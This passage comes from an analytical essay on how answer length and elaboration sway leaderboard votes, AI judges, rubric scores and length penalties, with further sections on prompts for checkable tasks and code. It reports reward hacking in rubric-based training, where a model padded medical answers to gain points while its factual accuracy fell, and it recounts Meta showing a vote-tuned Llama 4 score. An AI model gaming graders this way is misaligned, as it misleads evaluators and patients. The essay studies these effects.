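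With all four features included, the coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If one normalized unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other has a 56% chance of winning when the models are equally strong. That advantage equals about 43 points on the Arena's rating scale.

When LMSYS left length out of its model, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length. In Soumik's test of AI judges, by contrast, markdown mattered more than length for four of the five judges. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Soumik tried to add words without adding content, while longer answers in the Arena may well have contained more content.

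The table shows how some models' overall places changed.

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models were tied for sixth place before the adjustment and ranged from fourth to 18th after it. On the subset of hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to seventh and GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to 11th.

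The new ranking does not measure substance alone. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and notes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. In that case, the adjustment removes some credit the answer deserved. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials of length and markdown, which would address this.

Refusals may cause an error in the other direction. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, a commentary based on reading the published votes, attributes GPT-4o-mini's success over Claude 3.5 Sonnet partly to its distinctive use of lists and line breaks and partly to Claude refusing too many requests. Refusals are usually short and unformatted, so the regression would attribute some of the resulting losses to style, as AlpacaEval's regression can, and raise Claude's adjusted rank more than its answers justify.

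### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025, a developer's attempt to suit the Arena's voters became public. On April 5, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced the model Llama 4 Maverick and cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", the site's new name. This was not the version that people could download. It ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

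LMArena responded by releasing more than 2,000 of the model's matchups, with the votes. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also promised to add the public version to the ranking and to change its policies.

Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions of its models and that it had optimized this one for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labeled the entry experimental, although Meta didn't explain that the score wasn't for the public model.

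In the released matchups, the customized model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The unmodified version later ranked below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick*.

This suggests that a developer can gain votes by changing how a model writes, but it doesn't show how many of those votes are due to length, because the two versions also differed in tone and perhaps in content. In the same month, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) added emoji and positive or negative tone to the Arena's style controls. The experimental Maverick fell in the adjusted ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Length still had a coefficient of 0.238, close to the earlier 0.249, so a preference for cheerful answers doesn't fully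 explain voters' apparent preference for longer ones.

Private testing could also have inflated the score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents that some companies privately tested models on the Arena and published only selected results. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and each score has a standard error of 10 points. The highest-scoring version's score will be about 15 points too high on average, just by chance.

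### How vote rankings treat style now

LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, lists the style-controlled version as the default view of the Arena's text ranking for October 28, 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for length and markdown, and adds an adjustment for loading time.

In August 2025, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that it would stop applying the adjustment by default when ranking models that search the web, because style affected votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. A length coefficient estimated from one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

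Since July 2026, the operator, now called Arena, has also ranked models without new votes. Its *Product Changelog* describes a system of reward models based on millions of its users' past preferences. This system may carry over the voters' response to length, as reward models do in training, unless its designers correct for it.

### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

The answers that people vote on or grade differ in content as well as length. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports a more controlled test, in which the model's answer to a question stayed the same and only the explanation changed. The study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

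In the main test of length, 179 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) got 50% to 63% of them right. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third kind gave no reasons, just a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

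People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was long rather than short. The Bayes factor was 25, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't. There was stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor above 100, that short explanations raised confidence compared with the bare statement. These Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

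The long explanations raised people's trust in right and wrong answers alike and didn't help them tell the two apart. Steyvers and colleagues measured the chance that a person rates a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, where 50% is guessing. It was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, and there was moderate evidence of no real difference between them. The models' internal confidence reached about 75% to 78% on the same measure.

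This is the clearest evidence that people can approve of text more because it is longer, even when the extra length doesn't help them. The extra text did contain reasons, though, and a physicist reading why two carts have the same velocity after a collision might have spotted a bad one. Most of the participants lacked that expertise. They were like a rater comparing two answers on an unfamiliar subject, who can see that one has a fuller explanation but can't tell whether the explanation is right.

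In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and AI models compare answers with deliberate flaws. These raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. For most factual questions, it is hard to defend ranking a short answer below a false one, though the short answer may well deserve a low rating for what it leaves out.

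### Choosing an answer and using one

A rater sees two answers side by side, easily notices anything the shorter one leaves out, then votes and moves on. An ordinary user gets one answer and has to act on it, usually without seeing what a different one would have included. Raters are therefore more likely to notice extra detail, while users are affected more if it is wrong or wastes time.

Steyvers and colleagues also put people in roughly the user's position by having them answer multiple-choice questions after seeing a model's answer and explanation. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time and were about as accurate, with 51% correct against 52% for GPT-3.5, and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2. When they disagreed with the model, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. People who follow a model this closely have little chance to benefit from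 a better explanation or resist a worse one.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions using a model's answers. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answer, whether it was correct or incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Some kinds of elaboration can therefore help a user catch an error, even though supporting detail in general makes the error more convincing.

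Votes also leave out much of the effort of reading. At 240 words per minute, a typical planning brief that GPT-6 Astra wrote for *MA-Bench* without a word limit takes about 20 minutes longer to read than one it wrote with the limit. A rater who skims both might prefer the longer brief for its coverage, while an officer who has to read it all might not.

Controlled studies of how an answer's length affects reading time, comprehension or later editing seem to be scarce. Such studies would need to show each person only one answer, because someone who has read two versions can take a fact from one and attribute it to the other. Edits would be especially informative for emails, reports and other drafts. If users delete most of what an ambitious prompt adds, raters who preferred the longer draft were rewarding text that users didn't want.

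## Rubric grading: credit for coverage or for length

A grader who uses a rubric has to find particular content in an answer before awarding points for it, whereas people who vote between two answers don't have to explain what they liked. Padding should therefore add no points, but longer answers can still score higher because an answer that covers more will usually meet more of the criteria.

### How the points add up

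Take an invented rubric for the question "How should I treat a small burn?" and two answers to it.

| Criterion | Points | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Cover it with cling film or a clean dressing | 3 | No | Yes |
| See a doctor if the burn is deep or on the face | 4 | No | Yes |
| Gives advice that could make the burn worse | −4 | No | Yes |

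The long answer gets the penalty because it also suggests putting ice on the burn. A common way to calculate the score is

score = (points earned − penalties) / positive points available

The short answer scores 5 out of 12 (42%), and the long one scores 8 out of 12 (67%). Some rubrics instead give credit for each fault avoided, which would make the scores 9 out of 16 (56%) and 12 out of 16 (75%). Either way, the long answer wins even though the grader has no length bias and made no mistakes, because it gains more points from its extra coverage than it loses for its bad advice.

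The same arithmetic applies to each sentence that a model might add:

expected change in points = p·w − q·v

Here *p* is the chance that the sentence meets a criterion not yet met, *w* is that criterion's point value, *q* is the chance that it triggers a penalty, and *v* is the size of the penalty. A sentence with a one-in-ten chance of earning four points and a one-in-twenty chance of losing four adds 0.2 points on average, so it is worth including even though it will probably earn nothing. A model without access to the rubric can therefore raise its expected score by mentioning anything that might be on it.

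Pure padding is different because *p* is zero. A careful grader would give the padded answer on leap years the same two points out of three as the short one.

### Exam answers of very different lengths

In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against scoring standards extracted from the published exam papers.

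For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between 0.60 and 0.74. This correlation alone doesn't establish a strong preference for length. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet their average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875 of full marks. Luna's average rose from 0.790 to 0.934 as its reasoning effort increased, while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, Luna's 234-character answers scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's 538-character ones.

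The paper calls this an aggregation reversal, better known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when someone compares the data another way. It makes sense if we split length into two parts:

length = points made × characters per point

An answer that makes more of the required points is longer and better, so length correlates with score. A wordier writer uses more characters per point, which adds length without raising the score. A judge who gives credit only for the points made could therefore produce both results.

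The comparison between writers isn't conclusive because Luna and Sonnet differ in more than wordiness. If Sonnet's answers were slightly less accurate, a bonus for length could have offset that. Padding Luna's answers and grading them again would have tested this directly. The results for Luna alone are more convincing, since the judges clearly recognized that its answers had improved without getting longer. However, the improvement came from a reasoning setting, not a prompt.

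The correlation within questions may also be partly an artifact. The judges graded a blank sheet for each question, which had no length and always scored zero. If the calculation included it, the correlation would be about 0.58 even if the other seven answers all differed in length but got full marks.

### What the official answer contributes

The study then removed parts of the scoring standard for 12 of the questions and had the judges grade the same answers again. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

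Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference, with reliability at 0.880 before and 0.888 after. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, which they could solve themselves. But on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread of scores between writers shrank to about a third.

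A judge without an official answer has to decide what a good answer should contain, and may mistake a fuller answer for a better one. The study compared lengths only when judges used the rubric, so it doesn't show whether a length bias would appear without it.

Whether the judges had a 26-level rubric, less guidance or none, they scored the six writers' essays within 0.04 of one another. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to tell them apart. No human marked the essays, so we can't say which.

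Most ambitious prompts ask for work that is more like writing an essay than answering a question with an official answer, so the evidence against length bias is weakest for the tasks where people are most likely to use these prompts. A null result on the essays wouldn't show that an ambitious prompt had failed, because this grading method might miss a real improvement.

### Training a model to score well on rubrics

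Length can raise scores much more when rubrics mostly list things to include. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific questions. An AI judge scored several of the model's answers to each question against a rubric, and training made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. These rubrics give credit for each fault avoided, such as the alternative formula in the burn example.

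In the medical run that used the better of two judges, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria into two groups. Presence criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while absence criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail.

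| Criteria | Share of rubric points | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | 0.525 |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.005 |

The correlations compare answers to the same question at different stages of training, so differences in difficulty between questions don't affect them. As the answers got longer, they satisfied more presence criteria but were no better at avoiding faults. The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a model can meet with the same sentence in every answer. The share of these criteria satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

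The imbalance comes partly from how people and models write rubrics. It is easy to list the facts an answer should include, but nobody can list every way it might mislead a patient. An author can write a general criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", but the grader then has to check every claim. When few points are at stake for errors, the penalty in the formula for an added sentence is small, so adding more raises the expected score.

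### What happened to accuracy

Mahmoud and colleagues also had three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compare the answers from before and after training. The models used no rubric and rated each quality from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
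| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

The overall preference for the original model is partly due to the instructions. The judges without a rubric had to rate conciseness, and their prompt told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Different instructions might have narrowed or even reversed the gap.

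The fall in factual correctness should also be interpreted carefully, because the scale counts errors. A rating of 5 means one or two minor errors, and a 3 means three or four incorrect claims. If one claim in ten is false, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and an answer with 55 claims has five or six. The longer answer therefore gets a lower rating, even though its claims are equally reliable.

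Answers that met more presence criteria made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of false claims hardly changed (−0.01). The training probably made the model write more, with errors at about the usual rate, rather than making it much more careless. The longer answers can still be worse for a patient, who may act on any of the false claims and has no way of knowing which claims are false.

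### Lenient graders and incomplete rubrics

With a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, the medical answers grew to 4.1 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times for the stronger judge. The weaker judge also gave more undeserved credit as training went on. The three frontier models unanimously rejected 39% of its newly awarded points early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

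Many of these errors would help a broad, shallow answer. In about a third of the cases across all the training runs, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. In about a fifth, it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim. A stronger judge reduces this problem but wasn't enough to prevent the decline, since the ratings in the table above come from the run that used one. Even with that judge, the rubric offered little reward for leaving things out.

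Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their analysis on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and found smaller effects. The trained model's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and its rating for factual correctness fell by 0.42, compared with 0.85 in the original analysis. The researchers suggest that the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which absence criteria make up 22.5% of the points. But the training didn't use those rubrics, and the judges who rated factual correctness didn't see them, so the difference must come from something else, such as the kinds of question.

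### Telling the model what the rubric contains

To check another measurement, Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric's criteria in the model's prompt and asked for the best possible answer. Before any training, this raised the model's score from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. In the runs where they made this check, training without the criteria in the prompt never raised the score above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science.

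This prompt takes a demand for scope to the extreme by listing exactly the content that will earn points. The small model could already produce most of that content but usually couldn't predict that the grader wanted it. The rubric score here therefore in large part measures how well a model predicts what is on the list. A request to "be comprehensive" may raise the score by leading the model to include more guesses, but a user who knows what they need can ask for it directly.

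The number of criteria may explain why length seemed to matter so much more here than in the exam study. The exam rubrics had at most four criteria, and the models were already earning most of the marks. The medical rubrics had about 26 criteria each, and the model initially earned less than a third of the points. That left many more points to gain, most of which required extra content.

The two studies also show that results can depend on whether a researcher compares answers within or across questions. In the exam study, the correlation within questions misleadingly suggested length bias. In the medical study, answers with higher rubric scores tended to contain more false claims than other answers to the same question. Comparing across questions hid this, because difficult questions led both to lower rubric scores and to more errors.

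### Long research reports

Rubrics are also popular for grading deep research agents, which search the web and write reports that can run to tens of thousands of words. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 human-written criteria for 101 research tasks, with weights from −5 to +5. The negative criteria cover faults such as false statements, irrelevance and verbosity. AI judges graded reports from Google's, OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents.

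Longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's agents scored somewhat higher. The correlations between length and score were about 0.24 to 0.28, so length accounts for only about 6% to 8% of the variation in scores. The correlation was weaker for Perplexity, which wrote the shortest reports and had the lowest average score. These correlations compare reports on different tasks, so differences in task difficulty could make the link between length and score look stronger or weaker than it is.

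Sharma and colleagues think the correlation mainly reflects how much information the reports contain, but they acknowledge that judges could favor length even when checking one criterion at a time. They conclude that separating these explanations would take an experiment that varies length while holding information constant.

Judges could mark a criterion as partly satisfied, which earned half its points. In this sample, the half points didn't give the longer reports an advantage, though one might expect them to favor long reports that mention everything briefly. Removing partial credit lowered Perplexity's score the most, by 7.9 points, compared with 6.7 for OpenAI and 6.2 for Google.

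Accuracy raises the same issue as in the medical study. Sharma and colleagues report that Google's agent produced 111 citations with 81% accuracy, while Perplexity's produced 31 with 90% accuracy. That is about 90 accurate citations and 21 inaccurate ones for Google, compared with 28 and 3 for Perplexity. A rubric with many presence criteria favors the longer list, but someone who has to check every citation might prefer the shorter one.

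Elaborating a rubric can also make it worse. When Sharma and colleagues had a language model expand the criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement between the best AI judge and human graders on Google's reports fell from 0.76 to 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement. Short examples written by people improved agreement slightly.

Their rubrics also separate mandatory criteria from optional ones, which could help in testing ambitious prompts. If an ambitious prompt raises the score mostly on mandatory criteria, the bare prompt's answer was missing something essential. If it raises the score mostly on optional criteria, the added length provided extras, and their value depends on whether the reader wanted them.

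### Charging for each character

Another approach is to keep the rubric and subtract points for length. HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's benchmark for clinicians' questions, has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations. Its length-adjusted score is

adjusted score = *s* − 0.0000294 × (*L* − 2,000)

where *s* is the rubric score from 0 to 1 and *L* is the number of characters in the final answer. Suppose an answer of 4,400 characters, or a little over 700 words, earns 60% of the points. It is 2,400 characters over the mark, so it loses 2,400 × 0.0000294, or about 0.071, and its adjusted score is 52.9%. That loss of 7 points is about two-thirds of the gap between GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT for Clinicians in OpenAI's published results (48.1% and 59.0%).

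An answer under 2,000 characters gains points. At 1,000 characters the bonus is 2.9 points, and a blank answer would get 5.9.

This penalty uses one fixed rate for every model, unlike the regression behind length-controlled win rates. A fixed rate is easy to calculate and understand, but it treats every question alike.

The length penalty is small compared with the value of an important criterion. On a rubric with 40 positive points, a five-point criterion is worth 12.5% of the score, which would offset the penalty for about 4,250 extra characters. Even without seeing the rubric, a model can raise its expected score by writing several more paragraphs if one of them is likely to meet that criterion. The penalty mainly discourages text that is unlikely to add points.

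Other benchmarks subtract more for length. OpenAI's penalty for HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations from the original HealthBench, is 0.0000784 per character. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, which introduces Med Evidence Bench, uses a penalty of 0.0000575.

Whether a model counts as improved can depend on the rate. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model that gained 9.6 points on HealthBench while its answers grew by 1,377 characters. The table applies each rate to that result and to the 4,400-character example, counting from 2,000 characters.

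| Benchmark | Rate per character | Points lost at 4,400 characters | Trained model's gain after the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 0.0000294 | 7.1 | +5.6 |
| Med Evidence Bench | 0.0000575 | 13.8 | +1.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 0.0000784 | 18.8 | −1.2 |

Judges without a rubric rated the trained model's HealthBench answers slightly lower overall than the original model's (4.41 against 4.64). Only the steepest rate produces the same ranking.

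The middle rate isn't directly comparable with the others because Med Evidence Bench is in Chinese. A thousand Chinese characters hold roughly as much content as 600 English words, or about 3,500 English characters. Its equivalent rate is therefore closer to 0.000016 per English character, lower than the rate for HealthBench Professional.

### A penalty estimated from requests for detail

Med Evidence Bench estimated its rate by prompting two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. From the concise to the detailed prompt, DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters and Qwen's from about 820 to 2,500. Scores rose by an average of 5.8 points per 1,000 added characters.

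They rose even though the scoring includes an absence rule, under which a single safety-critical error reduces the score for the whole item to zero. The long answer in the burn example would probably have scored zero under this rule. But such errors were rare, so the risk of making one didn't outweigh the points available for extra content.

The researchers point out that this slope combines the effects of length and content. This is a serious problem when testing ambitious prompts, because the slope measures how much requests for detail raise the score. After the adjustment, a typical request for detail would appear to do nothing, even if all of its benefit came from useful content.

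When comparing models, the researchers treat the adjusted scores as a check on their main results and don't claim to have removed the influence of length. The adjustment didn't change the order of the ten models on cases built from real laboratory reports. On the simpler scenarios, it lowered Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's score from 0.453 to 0.407, which moved it out of second place, and raised Kimi-K3's from 0.442 to 0.456.

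Developers can also limit length directly. *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that answers HealthBench Professional questions. The agent that writes the final answer aims for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and may not exceed 4,000. Under the benchmark's length penalty, an answer in the target range would lose at most 2.9 points, and a 4,000-character answer would lose 5.9.

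The formula that Cruz and Rey-Blanco give for the benchmark score has no length term, so the length target may have been meant to help readers rather than to avoid the penalty. Their system scored 62.7%, higher than OpenAI's published results, but they also changed much else, including how it searches for evidence and checks drug safety, so the score doesn't show what the length target contributed. It does suggest that a system can do well on a long rubric without writing 5,000 characters.

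### A correction for bias or a price for time

A penalty meant to correct bias should equal the credit a judge gives to length alone, which varies by judge. That credit seems to have been small for the graders in the exam study, who had an official answer, and the padding experiments found judges with biases in both directions. A single rate therefore can't correct every judge's bias, and any penalty is too large for a judge who already ignores padding.

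A fixed-rate length penalty makes more sense as a way to account for the reader's time. At 240 words per minute, a person reads about 1,440 characters a minute, so HealthBench Professional in effect deducts about 4 points for each minute of reading. On this view, a padded answer should score lower than a short one with the same content, even if the judge is fair. Useful text should also be penalized, because reading it takes time too.

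The right length penalty depends on the reader. A doctor between appointments might set it higher than a patient who has all evening to read about a new diagnosis. Besides taking more time to read, a long answer can contain more errors. A per-character penalty is the same for true and false sentences, so it can't replace absence criteria that penalize errors.

For an ambitious prompt, this suggests dividing the gain in score by the number of characters added. A prompt that adds 8 points and 2,000 characters breaks even at 0.00004 per character. It would be worth using at HealthBench Professional's rate but not at HealthBench Hard's.

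When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues lifted the word limit, GPT-6 Astra's military planning briefs grew by about 4,750 words and scored 7.7 points higher. A length penalty of less than 0.000003 per character would cancel that gain, and HealthBench Professional's penalty is about ten times as large. The comparison is rough because the points come from different benchmarks. But a penalty that suits chat replies would rule out almost any long document, including one that a commander needs in full.

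## Results that do not depend on a rater

Elaboration doesn't by itself raise the score on tasks that can be checked without a rater. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong however much explanation surrounds it, and a program that crashes fails its tests whatever extra features it has. Urging a model to do better should therefore raise its accuracy on these tasks if it makes the model reason more carefully, but not if it only makes the work look better to a judge.

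Zhou and Ackerman's exhortation impressed judges, but a similar prompt had not improved results on benchmarks with checkable answers. Other tests on questions with known answers have mostly found small average effects or none.

### Payment, encouragement and politeness

Economists often measure how hard people work by paying them for simple tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave eight of these tasks to 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts.

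| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral instructions | 68.5% |
| States that there is no payment | 68.1% |
| Offers $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Tells the model it is a human participant, no payment | 68.6% |
| Tells the model it is a human participant, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

With the ordinary instructions, offering payment made a difference of half a point. The study's standard errors are consistent with a true effect between about −1 and +2 points. For individual models on individual tasks, most differences were within 10 points either way, or two answers out of 20, and they followed no pattern.

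Belotti and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model always exerts its maximum effort, on the grounds that the wording of a prompt doesn't alter the underlying computation. A reasoning model can think for longer or shorter periods, and Nahum and colleagues found that threats and discouragement changed how much models wrote. Extra thought had little room to help in this experiment, though, because the researchers had already set reasoning effort to high on models with an adjustable reasoning budget, and they marked any response over 2,048 tokens, reasoning included, as wrong.

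Encouragement is closer to "give it your all" than payment is. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) reports that encouragement raised accuracy on a set of factual questions by 2.2% when humans wrote it and by 0.6% when a language model did. Angry messages made almost no difference. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) covers a wider range of tasks, from medical questions to reading comprehension, and reports that emotional openings mostly caused small shifts in accuracy and that stronger wording added little.

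A small average effect can hide large effects on single questions. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, from the Wharton School, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested how politeness affects answers to 198 PhD-level science questions. They began the prompt with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each question 100 times with each wording.

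GPT-4o's accuracy was 61 points higher with one wording on one question, and 63 points higher with the other wording on a different question. With 100 attempts per wording, chance would rarely produce a gap above 25 points on any of the 198 questions, so the largest effects were almost certainly real. But they canceled out over the whole set. Meincke and colleagues used three separate standards for passing a question, requiring correct answers in all 100 attempts, at least 90, or at least 51. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the wordings by any of these standards. GPT-4o mini did slightly better with "please", but only by the loosest standard.

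These prompts don't ask for more effort, and both models are old. Still, the result explains how someone could sincerely believe in a favorite phrase. Adding it may really have improved the answer to one question, but it could worsen the answer to the next. To benefit, the person would have to know in advance which wording suits which question. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* offers some support for this, since a system trained to choose an emotional tone for each question produced more consistent gains than any fixed tone.

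Telling a model it is an expert may even reduce accuracy. According to Search Engine Journal's coverage of research on a prompting method called PRISM, detailed expert personas improve tone and clarity but make answers less factually accurate. Hu and colleagues' Quality Enhancement prompt also told the model it was an expert assistant. A judge who can't check the facts would notice the better tone but not the errors.

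### "Write better code"

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but a slow program can become many times faster. In January 2025, a data scientist asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a Python program that takes a million random numbers, picks out those whose digits add up to 30, and finds the difference between the smallest and largest of them. He then replied four times with only "write better code".

In a second run, he asked for fully optimized code from the start, defined what that meant, ruled out any code the problem didn't need and threatened a $100 fine. In the first three follow-ups, he told the model that it had been fined and should optimize further, and in the fourth he asked it to fix a bug. The table gives the speed of each program relative to the very first one, which took 657 milliseconds.

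| Round | "Write better code" | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1× | 59× |
| 1 | 2.7× | 9.1×, with a bug |
| 2 | 5.1×, after repairs | 65×, after repairs, with a bug |
| 3 | 4.1× | 100×, after repairs, with a bug |
| 4 | about 100× | 95×, bug fixed |

The vague request clearly produced better code in terms of speed, a hundredfold gain that does not depend on a rater's taste. In the first round, the model calculated every possible digit sum in advance instead of repeating the work, and in the last it used a tool that compiles Python into much faster machine code.

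The same replies also added many things nobody had requested. The first turned a short program into a configurable class. The third added another class to hold the results and made the program slower. The fourth added logging for a monitoring system, a clean shutdown procedure and a formatted table of timings. The detailed instructions led to the same speed with far less code, so the speed didn't depend on these additions, though someone reading the fourth version might well have taken them for part of the improvement.

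The detailed instructions also produced a first answer 59 times as fast as the original, a speedup that took four rounds of the vague request to surpass. Naming the goal seems to have helped more than asking for "better", but the fine, the definition and the request to plan ahead could each have contributed too.

The bug shows that an objective measurement can mislead too. For three rounds, the program added up a number's digits as they would appear in base 16, not base 10. Judged on speed alone, the faulty program (a 100× speedup) would have ranked above the correct one (95×).

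### Larger tests of requests for better code

One programming task can't show how often asking for better code works. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve model-written code, then tested ten techniques on four models, including Claude Opus 5.5. One technique was simply to ask for high-quality code.

When the models had a single attempt, that request made the code slightly worse by one measure. Static analyzers, which inspect code without running it, found more maintainability problems in every model's code. The code's complexity and the scores from AI judges hardly changed. If the request also made the programs longer, the analyzers may have found more problems only because they had more lines to inspect.

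The techniques didn't make programs more likely to work either. No technique changed correctness by more than the margin of error on problems from programming contests held after the models' training data ended. On HumanEval+, an older benchmark that the models had probably seen in training, almost every technique lowered the pass rate of the two strongest models, which already solved nearly every problem and so had more room to get worse than to improve.

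Four rounds of "write better code" use five calls to the model, so they should be compared with sending the original request five times and keeping the best program. Kadam tested this kind of approach with 4, 8 and 16 calls, using a static analyzer to help choose the best program. It matched or beat quality prompts, planning and self-refinement in at least 13 of 16 comparisons on each of several measures that weren't used in the choice, covering complexity, security and judges' scores. None of these measures covered speed, but part of the apparent benefit of asking for better work may come from having more attempts.

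More rounds can also do harm. Kadam describes an experiment in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised ten secure programs to improve them, and after five rounds critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. In another, CodeLlama-70B made its own programs slower when prompted to refine them. Both models are old, but the results suggest that the steep gain in the digit-sum task isn't typical. Kadam found that self-refinement helps mainly when the model gets outside feedback, such as test results or measured running times. The data scientist measured each version but didn't give the model the timings, so the final speedup was partly luck.

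### Agents that write more tests

Coding agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps, have more ways to be thorough. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines their habit of writing new tests while fixing a bug, using 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. A fix counted as working if it passed the project's own tests, so an agent's extra tests could help only by leading to a better fix.

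Two models were also told to write at least one new test file. Two others, which already wrote tests on most issues, were told not to.

| Model | Added instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 317 | 304 | −43.1% |
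| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 300 | 291 | −14.0% |

GPT-5.2 is the clearest case. It had written test files on only 12 issues, and the new instruction led it to write them on another 466. It solved 27 issues it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. This resembles the canceling effects in the politeness experiment, but here each model tried each issue only once per prompt, so running the same prompt twice might have produced similar gains and losses.

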